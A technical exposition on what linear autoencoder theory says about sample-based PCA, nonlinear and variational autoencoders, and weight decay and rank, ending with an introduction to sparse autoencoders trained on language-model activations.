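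This argument covers only the points where AdamW could settle, not whether or how quickly a run reaches them. It could be tested directly by repeating Shi and colleagues' experiment with AdamW and measuring the shrinkage along each direction as well as the stretch ratio. Without such a test, a user who relies on the Landscape Theorem should keep the penalty in the loss, or at least finish the run with plain gradient descent on the penalised loss.

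## How much of the true subspace a finite sample reveals

The guarantees so far concern S, the covariance matrix of the training points. Someone who trains an autoencoder usually wants directions that also describe new data from the same population, whose covariance matrix is S*. Even if training finds the leading subspace of S, the sample determines whether that subspace is close to the leading subspace of S*. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) connects the optimisation and sampling questions for a linear autoencoder with tied weights and one latent unit. At every global minimum, the weight vector is a leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix used in the loss, whether sample or population.

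Training on a finite sample therefore leads to the sample's direction, and a better optimiser only brings the result closer to that direction, not to the true one. Two runs on the same data can agree perfectly and have the same error. Shi and colleagues trained each autoencoder on its own sample, so their experiment tested together how well training finds the sample's direction and how close that direction is to the true one.

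### The eigengap at the cut-off

Let τ_1², τ_2², … be the population's variances along its own principal directions, and let E be the largest amount by which the sample misstates the variance along any direction. If θ is the largest angle between the two leading subspaces, then

sin θ ≤ 2E/(τ_k² − τ_{k+1}²).

*Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states this form of a theorem that Davis and Kahan proved in 1970. The version statisticians usually quote has a gap between population and sample variances in the denominator, so it also requires control of the sample variances. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) removes that requirement but introduces the factor 2.

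For planes in three dimensions, the bound follows from the reconstruction loss. Suppose the population has the variances of the box, 4, 1 and 0.25, and the sample's leading plane is tilted by θ from the population's. A plane's error is the variance along its normal. On the population, the tilted plane's error is at least g sin²θ above the minimum, where g = τ_2² − τ_3². On the sample, the tilted plane has the lowest error. The difference between the two planes' errors must therefore change by at least g sin²θ between the population and the sample. If a and b are the planes' unit normals, this change cannot exceed 2E sin θ, because aaᵀ − bbᵀ has the eigenvalues sin θ, −sin θ and 0. Dividing g sin²θ ≤ 2E sin θ by g sin θ gives the bound, sin θ ≤ 2E/g.

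With E = 0.1, the box's gap of 0.75 limits the tilt to about 15 degrees. For variances of 4, 1.01 and 1, the right-hand side is 20, so the bound doesn't restrict θ. Only the gap at k matters for the subspace, so a sample can determine the subspace well while hardly determining the individual components. With variances of 4, 3.99 and 0.25, the estimated plane is within about 3 degrees of the true one, but there is no guarantee for u_1 alone, because the bound for a single direction uses the smaller of the gaps to its neighbours, here 0.01.

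The same gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues determines how fast the learned subspace makes its final rotation during training. When the gap is small, the autoencoder may take a long time to settle on a subspace that would have been different with another sample.

### A threshold for recovering one direction

The bound allows for the worst possible sampling error, and it gives no useful information when there are about as many dimensions as points. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the sample variances spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)² when m and n are large, where γ = m/n is the number of dimensions per point. At n = m, the largest is close to 4, so E is about 3.

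A specific model gives a sharper answer. In the spiked covariance model, the population covariance is

S* = I + βuuᵀ,

where u is a direction of length one. The variance is 1 + β along u and 1 along every perpendicular direction. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives what happens when m and n grow together at a fixed ratio. The sample's first principal direction u_1 carries information about u only if

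n/m > 1/β².

Above this threshold, the squared overlap between the two directions is

(u_1·u)² = (1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β),

and the sample variance along u_1 is σ_1² = (1 + β)(1 + γ/β). Below it, the overlap tends to zero and σ_1² is (1 + √γ)², as it would be for pure noise. *Sparse PCA* (2024) calls the threshold the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

For β = 2 and n = m, the squared overlap is 0.5, so even perfect optimisation returns a direction 45 degrees from the true one. The table shows other sample sizes for β = 2, where the true variance along u is 3.

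| Points per dimension, n/m | Sample variance along u_1 | Squared overlap with u | Variance of new data along u_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 0.93 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 0.99 | 2.99 |

Less reliable directions have larger variance in the sample, so a large leading variance is not evidence of a real component without a comparison to (1 + √γ)².

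The threshold comes from a competition between u and the noise. Place u along the first axis, and let t_1, t_2, … be the sample variances of the other coordinates along their own principal directions. For large samples, an eigenvalue s of S above all the t_j must satisfy

s = (1 + β)[1 + (1/n) Σ t_j/(s − t_j)].

At the upper edge of the noise, s = (1 + √γ)², the sum divided by n equals √γ, so the right-hand side is (1 + β)(1 + √γ). As s increases beyond the edge, the left-hand side rises and the right-hand side falls, so they meet only if the right-hand side is larger at the edge. This requires β > √γ; otherwise, no sample variance lies above the noise.

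In finite samples the change is not perfectly sharp, but Nadler shows that u_1 can still suddenly lose its relation to u when the largest variance due to noise exceeds the variance due to the signal. If the population has several such directions, each has its own threshold. With n = m and strengths of 2 and 0.5, an autoencoder with two latent units would learn something about the stronger direction, but the rest of its capacity would fit noise.

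Conde Mendes and colleagues find the same threshold for approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that many researchers believe is the best efficient method for such problems. Prior knowledge can help, such as knowing that u has only a few non-zero entries, and so can structure that does not appear in the covariance.

### What shrinkage can repair

Changing λ changes the shrinkage factor 1 − λ/σ_i² along each sample direction u_i but does not rotate u_i. Whether the shrinkage lowers the test error depends on what the output should match.

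Take one latent unit with the factor p, and let c² be the squared overlap (u_1·u)². If the target is the new input itself, the expected error is

tr(S*) − (2p − p²)(1 + βc²),

which is lowest at p = 1. Shrinking a direction that the autoencoder keeps therefore raises this error. When n < m, weight decay can still lower it by removing the random encoder weights along directions without sample variance.

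Suppose instead that each input is a clean signal along u plus noise of variance 1 in every direction, and that the target is the signal. The error is then

β − 2pβc² + p²(1 + βc²),

and the best factor is p = βc²/(1 + βc²). For β = 2 and n = m, this is 0.5. It lowers the error from 2 at p = 1 to 1.5, whereas someone who knew u could reach 0.67. The difference is the cost of the wrong direction, and no choice of λ recovers it.

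For a single direction, weight decay can produce the best factor exactly. Setting 1 − λ/σ_1² equal to it gives

λ = (1 + γ/β)²,

which is 2.25 in the example. But the right λ varies with the strength of the signal, from (1 + √γ)² just above the threshold to nearly 1 for a very strong direction. One λ cannot suit several directions at once.

Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, treat the related problem of cleaning the training points themselves. As *Optimal singular value shrinkage for operator norm loss* (2020) explains, these methods also keep the noisy singular vectors and change only the singular values, and the best change depends on how one measures the error. For squared error in the spiked model, the best factor works out at

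√((σ_i² − 1 − γ)² − 4γ)/σ_i²

above the noise edge and zero below it. This is smaller than the best factor for new points, because u_1 has already adapted to the noise in the training points. The table compares both with weight decay for n = m.

| Strength β | Sample variance | Best factor for new points | Best factor for training points | Weight decay, λ = 2.25 | Weight decay, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
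| 0 (noise edge) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 22.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A λ of 4 removes all the noise directions but shrinks the real ones too much. A λ of 2.25 shrinks the real ones less, but any spare latent units then carry noise. Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, argues that convex penalties on the reconstructed matrix, such as the nuclear norm, are always suboptimal for this kind of denoising. Weight decay penalises the map W2W1 instead, but it involves the same trade-off between removing noise and preserving signal. A user who wants a clean signal can avoid this trade-off by computing the shrinkage factors separately after training.

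### Large autoencoders on finite samples

The formulas above describe the end of training, while Golikov and colleagues track both the training loss and the population loss throughout it. Their autoencoder has tied weights and no penalty, and gradient flow starts from Gaussian weights of variance ω². They let the dimension m, the number of latent units k, the number of data points n and 1/ω² grow together, and distinguish five basic regimes by which of these grows fastest.

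| Regime | Relative sizes | Behaviour in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large data | n much larger than m, k and 1/ω² | Training and population loss follow the same curve |
| Mean-field | k and 1/ω² much larger than m and n | Each sample direction grows along its own logistic curve |
| Narrow latent layer | k much smaller than m, n and 1/ω² | Units align with the leading sample directions or get trapped |
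| Small data | n much smaller than m, k and 1/ω² | Training loss falls while population loss hardly moves |
| Free | 1/ω² much smaller than m, k and n | The starting weights dominate, and no full solution exists yet |

The narrow latent layer is closest to ordinary dimension reduction. Its behaviour is easiest to see with a single unit. Let c_i be the unit's weight along the sample direction u_i, a its squared length and r = Σ σ_i²c_i². In the time units of Golikov and colleagues,

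dc_i/dt = c_i[(2 − a)σ_i² − r].

If a is below 2, the unit's components along high-variance directions grow relative to the others, and the unit turns towards u_1. If a is above 2, those components shrink relative to the others, and the unit turns towards directions in which the sample varies little or not at all. Meanwhile, a moves towards 1 at the rate 4r(1 − a). If a drops below 2 before r reaches zero, the unit starts turning towards u_1. Otherwise, all movement stops and the unit stays in directions that contain no training data. The earlier example of a poor local minimum, which has tied weights (0, 2) and a = 4, is such a point.

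For Gaussian data, a fraction w = 1 − n/m of the directions has no sample variance when n < m. Writing κ = mω² for the initial squared length, Golikov and colleagues find that trapping requires κ > 2 and

κ²w²/(κ − 1) > 4.

With three dimensions per data point, the critical κ is about 7.85. Initial weights with variance 1/m give κ = 1, which is safe. If n is at least m, no finite κ leads to a trap.

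When the units do align, the population loss approaches its final value exponentially fast, but the gap in the training loss, after rescaling by m/k, shrinks only as 3/(8t), because the largest sample variances lie close together just below (1 + √γ)². The squared weight along a direction grows in proportion to e^(qσ_i²), where q is about 2t, so late in training the unit's weight is still spread over directions of almost equal variance. The average variance of these directions, weighted by squared weight, is then 3/(2q), or 3/(4t), below the upper edge, and the loss gap is half that distance.

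The population loss does not show this slow phase because Golikov and colleagues assume an isotropic population, with variance 1 in every direction and therefore no leading subspace. Once the units have the right length, every orientation reconstructs new data equally well, and further training only fits sampling noise. The result does not justify stopping early when the population has real components, because the slow rotation may be what finds them. In the mean-field regime with n = m, however, the training loss falls faster than the population loss, as t^(−3/2) compared with t^(−1/2).

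The theorems also hold only over fixed time intervals as the sizes grow, and the late-time rates come from the limiting equations, after the sizes have gone to infinity. In any finite sample, the top variances are distinct, so the training loss should eventually converge exponentially at a rate set by the gaps between them. Golikov and colleagues disclose that a language model helped substantially with the proofs of these limits, and that they checked the proofs themselves.

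Their numerical check used CIFAR-10 images as vectors of 3,072 numbers. They first rescaled the data so that the covariance of all 50,000 training images was approximately the identity, then trained a single latent unit on 1,024 of the images. Sixteen random starts at each of four values of κ followed the predicted courses, including the trap at κ = 10, except that runs at the critical value departed from the prediction late in training. They computed the population loss here from the isotropic formula, not from test images, and checked the 3/(8t) rate on Gaussian data. The rescaling removes the principal components of the full image collection, so the experiment supports the training equations but does not show how well an autoencoder recovers the true components of images.

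### Test error and double descent

In many models, test error peaks when the number of parameters or dimensions is close to the number of training points, then falls as that number grows further, a pattern known as double descent. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) proves that plain linear autoencoders do not show it as the middle layer widens. The optimal subspaces are nested as the number of latent units k increases, so adding a unit can only bring the projection of a new point closer to that point. Even if the extra direction is pure noise, it still captures some of the input.

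Denoising autoencoders behave differently. Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, train a linear one to map noisy inputs X + A to clean targets X, where A is a single fixed draw of noise. With a vanishing product penalty, the solution is

W2W1 = X_k(X + A)⁺,

where X_k is the best rank-k approximation of X and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero singular values. When m is close to n, some singular values of X + A are tiny, and their inverses greatly amplify the noise in new inputs.

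For clean data of low rank r and m ≥ n + r, Ham and colleagues split the test error into two parts. One comes from the signal that the autoencoder drops or shrinks, and it falls as k increases. The other comes from noise in the test inputs and is approximately

[η²/(m − n)] Σ α_i²/(1 + α_i²),

where η² is the total noise variance of a test input, α_i compares the i-th singular value of X with the training noise, and the sum covers the k directions kept. For fixed n and k, this part is ten times larger at m = 1.1n than at m = 2n. A narrower layer lowers it by shortening the sum, but does not remove the peak. The rank limit selects directions of the clean output, while the small singular values belong to the noisy input. Applying PCA to the inputs first would discard them.

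This result depends on the noise being fixed. If training draws fresh noise at every step or uses a fixed positive product penalty, the inverses stay bounded. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that for linear denoisers trained on fixed noisy copies, the peak remains even at the best level of training noise.

Ham and colleagues also add a skip connection, which passes the input directly to the output so that the two matrices only have to learn to subtract the noise. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to rank 100, this made the peak much smaller, in line with their formula. However, the leading term of the error becomes η²(1 − k/m). Returning the noisy input unchanged gives an error of η², so with a narrow middle layer the skip connection gains stability by leaving most of the noise in place.

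## What carries over to nonlinear autoencoders

In a nonlinear autoencoder, an activation function g acts on each latent unit, so the output for an input x is W2g(W1x + b1) + b2. Common choices of g are tanh, which is S-shaped, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This nonlinearity cannot bring the training error below that of PCA.

Let the columns of H be the latent codes of the n training points. Each reconstruction is a column of W2H plus the same vector b2. For centred data, the best b2 cancels the mean of W2H, which leaves W2(H − H̄), where every column of H̄ is the average code. This matrix has rank at most k because W2 has k columns, so by the Eckart–Young theorem the error is at least the sum of the discarded variances. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, credit this limit to Bourlard and Kamp and to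 Baldi and Hornik.

The proof does not depend on how the encoder computes H, so the same limit applies to an encoder of any depth as long as the decoder is linear. The limit is relative to PCA on the same points. On new points, a nonlinear autoencoder could still beat a linear one that has fitted sampling noise.

A nonlinear decoder removes this limit. For the eight corners of the box, the sum x_1 + x_2 + x_3 takes eight different values, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of one. A single latent unit that holds this sum therefore identifies the corner, and a decoder with one layer of ReLU units can map each value back to its corner with zero error. With a linear decoder and one latent unit, the error is at least 1.25. *Learning the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Trajectories* (2026) relies on nonlinear decoding in the same way for 64-dimensional data from a chain of coupled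 oscillators. According to the paper, a deep autoencoder with a single latent unit should reconstruct the data poorly but still much better than PCA.

The limit is also uninformative when k is at least as large as m, because PCA then discards no variance and its error is zero. Sparse autoencoders usually have k at least as large as m.

### Better features at a higher loss

A nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder may still learn something that PCA misses. Conde Mendes and colleagues constructed data in which this happens. Each point is

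x = au + S(cv + z),

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and a and c are two random factors with mean zero. The matrix S rescales the component along v to have variance 1, the same as the noise. The factors depend on each other but are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is I + E[a²]uuᵀ, where E denotes the average. It contains no trace of v, and adding more units to a linear autoencoder would not help it find v.

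In their main example, a is a standard Gaussian, and c is −√2 if |a| is below 0.674 and √2 otherwise. Points far from the centre along u, in either direction, therefore tend to have a positive coordinate along v. The product of the two coordinates, ac, averages zero, but a²c averages 0.70. The correlation exponent, which Conde Mendes and colleagues define as the smallest power j for which E[aʲc] is not zero, is therefore 2 in this example.

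Their autoencoder has one latent unit with tied weights, so its output is wg(w·x). For a w of length one, expanding the square gives the loss

E‖x‖² − E[2zg(z) − g(z)²], with z = w·x.

Training therefore maximises the average of f(z) = 2zg(z) − g(z)². For a linear unit, f(z) is z², whose average is the variance along w, so the optimum depends only on the covariance. For ReLU, f(z) is z² when z is positive and zero otherwise, which equals ½z² + ½z|z|. The second term has a higher average in directions where the values of z largest in magnitude are mostly positive. In the example, a mixture of u and v is such a direction, though neither is on its own.

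For tanh, f(z) = f(−z), so this kind of skewness has no effect. Tanh can detect v through E[a³c], a fourth-order moment of the data. ReLU generally cannot use that moment, because the symmetric part of its f is only ½z², which again gives the variance. A quadratic activation, g(z) = z², does not find even u quickly, because f then contains −z⁴, which penalises directions of large variance.

| Activation | Finds u | Finds v, exponent 2 | Finds v, exponent 3 |
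|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| Quadratic | no | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | not always |
| tanh | yes | not always | yes |
| ELU, Swish, GELU, sigmoid | yes | yes | yes |

The nonlinear rows come from a theorem about gradient flow on the population loss, with the length of w held fixed. From a random start in d dimensions, the overlaps of w with u and v are both about 1/√d. The overlap with u grows exponentially, and its square (or cube, for exponent 3) then drives the overlap with v. Within a time proportional to log d, both overlaps reach a size that does not shrink to zero as d grows. "Not always" means that, for some distributions of a and c, the flow fails to find v on this time scale.

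A "yes" means that some length of w works, but a much larger length may fail. The theorem covers only the early growth and applies to smooth approximations of activations such as ReLU. With only one unit, "finding" both directions means that w has some overlap with each, so the latent unit mixes the two factors rather than separating them.

For finite samples, Conde Mendes and colleagues calculated the best weights with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous here. They compared the results with training runs in 2,000 dimensions, averaged over 30 datasets. The predictions closely matched the runs for the activations in the main comparison, but failed for tanh unless its argument was rescaled. Detecting u took more samples with every nonlinear activation than with the linear one.

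The linear autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both training and test data. This is because every output of the one-unit autoencoder lies on the line through w, and the closest point on that line to x is the projection of x, which a linear unit computes exactly when w has length one. No other activation can give a lower error for the same direction.

The order reversed when they used w to predict the sign of a point's coordinate along v. The linear autoencoder did no better than chance, while those that had found v made substantially fewer errors. This task favours the nonlinear models by design, since its labels depend only on the direction that PCA misses. The comparison between ReLU and ELU is more informative because both are nonlinear. ReLU had a higher test loss but classified better once there were enough samples, so choosing between them by test loss would have selected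 the worse representation for the task.

### Components in sequence

Refinetti and Goldt studied how autoencoders with one nonlinear hidden layer learn ordinary principal components. Their data combine noise with a few directions whose variance grows in proportion to the dimension, and each training step uses a new input. They derived equations that describe training when the dimension is very large and the number of latent units k is fixed. The derivation is heuristic, and they conjecture that the equations are exact.

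In these equations, the variance along a principal direction sets how fast the encoder learns that direction. In a simulation with three S-shaped units and 1,000-dimensional data with three strong directions, the error fell in steps. The plateaus matched the PCA error for one, two and three components, as in a linear autoencoder. How clearly the plateaus appear depends on how far apart the variances are.

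A nonlinear autoencoder can reach the PCA error only if its units behave almost linearly, which requires conditions that linear autoencoders do not need. An S-shaped unit is nearly linear only for small inputs. After the unit's weights have aligned with a principal direction, its encoder weights shrink roughly as t^(−1/6), where t is training time, and its decoder weights grow roughly as t^(1/6) to compensate.

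A simple calculation gives the same exponent. If the decoder weight has size s and the encoder weight size 1/s, the remaining curvature causes an error proportional to 1/s⁴. Gradient descent then increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s⁵, so s grows as t^(1/6) and the error falls as t^(−2/3). Reducing this error tenfold takes about 32 times as long. Weight decay would stop the decoder from growing indefinitely, so a penalised autoencoder of this kind would keep some of its curvature.

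Tied weights prevent this rescaling. In the simulations, S-shaped units with tied weights did barely better than chance. Conde Mendes and colleagues also tie the weights and still find u with tanh, but they measure the direction of w, which can be right even when the reconstruction is poor. Their leading direction also has much less variance.

ReLU units need untied weights and trained biases. Training makes the biases large and positive, so most inputs fall where ReLU is linear. In Refinetti and Goldt's network, this leaves a small constant error that a decoder bias could cancel. Without trained biases, the error was roughly that of PCA with k/2 components. This would be expected if ReLU units worked in pairs, because two units can reproduce one linear unit using z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

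The latent units still mix the components. Refinetti and Goldt explain this by the rotational symmetry of the loss, but they treat rotating the units before the activation as equivalent to rotating them afterwards. The equivalence is exact only for linear units, though it becomes a good approximation late in training, when the S-shaped units are nearly linear.

They removed the mixing with a rule similar to Sanger's, in which unit i learns from the error that the first i units leave. On synthetic data whose principal directions were sine waves, the first unit then recovered the leading wave. The final reconstruction error was as low as before, although it can rise temporarily during training. With 64 units trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the first five units gave a recognisable reconstruction, whereas the first five of an ordinary autoencoder produced a sweatshirt mixed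 with traces of trousers.

The equations also fit training on 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images when Refinetti and Goldt inserted the images' covariance matrix. For these autoencoders, the images behaved like Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Conde Mendes and colleagues later showed that this equivalence does not always hold. A ReLU autoencoder finds v in their data, although Gaussian data with the same covariance, I + E[a²]uuᵀ, would contain no information about v.

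### Variational autoencoders and local principal directions

In a linear variational autoencoder, a diagonal encoder covariance makes each latent unit represent one principal component. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, argue that it has a similar effect locally in nonlinear ones. They call this accidental because they assume researchers chose the diagonal covariance for computational convenience.

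Near a latent code, the decoder is approximately linear, with a matrix J of derivatives called the Jacobian. Let J have columns c_1, …, c_k, and let d_j be the variance of the noise that the encoder adds to unit j. As in the linear case, this noise causes an average error of Σ d_j‖c_j‖², and the KL term charges −ln d_j for each unit. For a fixed total charge, the product of the d_j is fixed, and the lowest possible error is proportional to

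(‖c_1‖² ‖c_2‖² … ‖c_k‖²)^{1/k}.

The best rotation of the latent coordinates again makes the columns perpendicular. In an example by Rolínek and colleagues, the columns have squared lengths of 50 and 3. Rotating the latent coordinates by 45 degrees changes these to 30.5 and 22.5, and raises the lowest error possible at the same penalty from 24.5 to 52.4.

Their theorem states that every local minimum of a simplified problem is global and has perpendicular columns at every data point. The problem assumes that each latent unit is either precise or unused. In their experiments, the corresponding approximation of the KL term stayed within 3% of the true value for at least 90% of training. The theorem also allows the rotation and the noise to be set separately at every data point, which is a more serious simplification. A real decoder has one set of weights for all points, and those weights may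 not be able to produce all these settings at once.

To test the prediction, they measured how far the latent axes were from the local axes given by an SVD of the decoder's Jacobian, with zero meaning perfect alignment. The first column of results is for a VAE with a diagonal covariance. For the synthetic data and dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in size, position and orientation, this was a β-VAE, which changes the weight of the KL term.

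| Data | Diagonal covariance | Full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.11 |
| MNIST | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |

The comparison with a full covariance is the most informative, because a full covariance removes the restriction that supposedly causes the alignment. The diagonal version was better aligned on every dataset, but on MNIST it was still closer to a random decoder than to perfect alignment.

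A little over two years later, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) called their earlier argument "technically incomplete" as a link between linear VAEs and PCA, because perpendicular columns need not point along the directions of largest variance. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, they added a proof for the linear case. They also hypothesised that VAEs often assign each latent unit to a meaningful property of an image, such as size or colour (known as disentanglement), because these properties happen to coincide with the local directions of variance in the standard test images.

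They tested the claim that VAEs follow local variance by training a network to make small changes to the images that favoured a mixed representation but preserved the underlying properties. Their score was the average gap in information between the two latent units that carry the most information about a property. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, a β-VAE's score fell from 0.60 to 0.09 with these changes, but it was 0.66 with random noise of the same maximum size. On dSprites it fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but noise alone lowered it to 0.14. A method that is not a VAE kept its scores on both datasets. The experiment supports the claim and shows that the directions VAEs follow need not be the ones a user wants.

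Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, explains more exactly why the alignment is imperfect. If the decoder D has noise variance η² and the KL term has weight β, the VAE's objective is best when the encoder's covariance matrix Σ_x satisfies

Σ_x⁻¹ = I + (1/βη²) E[JᵀJ − (x − D(z))ᵀD″],

where D″ contains the decoder's second derivatives and the average is over latent codes z for the input x. A diagonal Σ_x requires the average to be diagonal, but not J^TJ at each code. Its off-diagonal entries can cancel between codes or against the second term. In a linear decoder, D″ is zero and J is constant, so no such cancellation is possible. Allen also proves that perpendicular columns are not sufficient for disentanglement. The amount by which the decoder stretches each latent axis must also depend only on the position along that axis.

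Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also tested the role of the diagonal covariance. They used a normalising flow to give the encoder a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. Over ten random starts, the average gap score fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D. The scores varied widely between starts, with a standard deviation of 0.179 for the ordinary β-VAE on Shapes3D, but four other measures also fell. This agrees with the full-covariance experiment of Rolínek and colleagues, although a flow changes more than the local axes.

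### Weight decay and rank in deep networks

In the two-layer linear autoencoder, weight decay removes weak directions. Additional linear layers strengthen this effect. Suppose that L layers are aligned and carry a principal direction through weights whose product is p. The sum of the squared weights is at least Lp^{2/L}, so the lowest loss along that direction is

σ²(1 − p)² + λLp^{2/L}.

For L = 2, minimising this loss gives the soft threshold. For the box at λ = 0.5, a two-layer network keeps u_2 with a factor of 0.5. With four layers, the loss along u_2 is (1 − p)² + 2√p. This equals 1 at p = 0 and is larger for every p between 0 and 1, so dropping u_2 minimises the loss. The four-layer network still keeps u_1, with a factor of 0.87.

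*Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025) estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the states of a chaotic physical system. It trains a nonlinear autoencoder with several linear layers at the end of a deep encoder to encourage low-rank codes, then applies PCA to the codes and discards directions with negligible singular values. The linear theory suggests some caution about such counts. With weight decay, a weak but real direction may fall below the threshold, and even without weight decay, it may appear only late in training.

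Exact rank is a poor measure for trained networks because small random entries give a matrix full rank, so researchers often use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the box with k = 2, the decoder's stable rank is 1.84 at λ = 0.2 and 1.57 at λ = 0.5, although its exact rank is 2 in both cases.

*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves that weight decay produces matrices of low stable rank on average in certain nonlinear networks. In its experiments, stronger weight decay lowered the stable rank even when the network had few layers and misclassified many examples, so low rank does not prove that a network has found the right structure. The paper also proves that in certain deep linear networks, every matrix before the last has rank one.

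*Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) states the rank-one result for deep linear networks without restriction. The result cannot hold for an autoencoder that reconstructs two or more directions. The rank of a product is at most the rank of each factor, so if the whole map has rank two, every layer must have rank at least two.

Experiments on regression networks also suggest that the strength of weight decay matters. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compared four strengths, from 0 to 0.001, on one dataset. Only the strongest aligned the features with the weights, and the paper links this alignment to low rank. Training can have a low-rank structure even without a penalty. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) describes a theorem that all weight updates stay within a fixed low-dimensional subspace when a deep linear network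 learns a low-rank target. The weights themselves may still have full rank.

None of these general results establishes a threshold like λ < σ_i² for a deep nonlinear autoencoder. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the known connections between weight decay and low rank as results for idealised settings.

### Which linear results persist

Many deep autoencoders have the same latent-space symmetry as linear ones. Suppose the encoder ends with a linear step, z = Aφ(x) + a, and the decoder begins with another, Bz + b, where φ and the rest of the decoder can be arbitrarily complicated. For any invertible G, replacing A by GA, a by Ga and B by BG⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. As in the linear case, a loss that depends only on the outputs therefore cannot determine a basis for the latent space. Equal weight decay on these layers reduces this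 freedom to rotations and reflections.

The imbalance formula also carries over. Under gradient flow with the penalty λ on A, a and B, the matrix AAᵀ + aaᵀ − BᵀB shrinks as e^(−4λt), and without a penalty it stays constant. Shi and colleagues relied on the same mechanism in their classifiers that end in two linear layers. But balance no longer makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, because φ and the later layers of the decoder lie between these matrices and the input and output.

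A nonlinear activation directly on the latent units breaks the rotational symmetry. With ReLU, swapping units still leaves the output unchanged, as does multiplying a unit's encoder weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder weights by the same number. Even without the rotational symmetry, training may not find the principal components, because it may favour one rotation only weakly or favour one that doesn't align the units with them.

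Unlike linear autoencoders, nonlinear ones can have poor local minima. Suppose a box autoencoder has a single ReLU unit that computes ReLU(x_1 − 3). Since x_1 is never more than 2, the unit is inactive for every corner, and small changes to its weights have no effect. With a decoder bias of zero, the loss is 5.25 and no small change can lower it. The encoder ReLU(x_1 + 2), with decoder weights u_1 and bias −2u_1, has a loss of only 1.25. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that gradient training of nonlinear autoencoders finds only local minima in general.

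| Status | Result from the linear theory | Conditions or exceptions in nonlinear autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to persist | The PCA error is a lower limit | Linear decoder and k < m |
| Proved to persist | Reconstruction alone cannot fix the latent basis, and weight decay leaves a rotation | Linear steps on both sides of the latent code |
| Proved to persist | Weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially | The same, under gradient flow |
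| Observed, with partial theory | Training finds strong components first | Shallow networks, untied weights and, for ReLU, trained biases |
| Observed, with partial theory | A diagonal encoder covariance aligns the latent units | Local and often imperfect alignment |
| Observed, with partial theory | Weight decay lowers the rank | No known general threshold for each direction |
| Fails in general | Every local minimum is global | Inactive ReLU units are a counterexample |
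| Fails in general | Tying the weights does not raise the lowest reachable error | S-shaped units need a small encoder and a large decoder |
| Fails in general | The covariance matrix determines what the autoencoder learns | Some activations also respond to higher moments |

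## What carries over to sparse autoencoders

The autoencoders discussed so far mostly compress their inputs. A sparse autoencoder usually has far more latent units than input dimensions, but training lets only a few of them be active on any one input. Researchers mostly train these autoencoders on the internal activations of language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents a token by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are the inputs x. As in the nonlinear autoencoders above, the latent code and the reconstruction are

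z = g(W1x + b1) and x̂ = W2z + b2,

and the usual loss for one input is

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ z_i.

Here g is ReLU, so the latent values z_i are never negative and their sum is their L1 norm. The coefficient β sets the strength of this sparsity penalty. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need the penalty, because its g keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the others to zero. A typical TopK autoencoder for the small language model GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, has 16,384 latent units, with 64 active on each token.

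Single entries of an activation vector rarely have one clear meaning. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, that each feature has its own direction, and that few features are present at once. Users of sparse autoencoders hope that each decoder column will match one such direction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trace this hope to earlier work whose aim was to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might make it possible to check whether a model has certain safety properties. For this purpose, each unit must carry a single true direction, but the units can be in any order and the directions need not be perpendicular.

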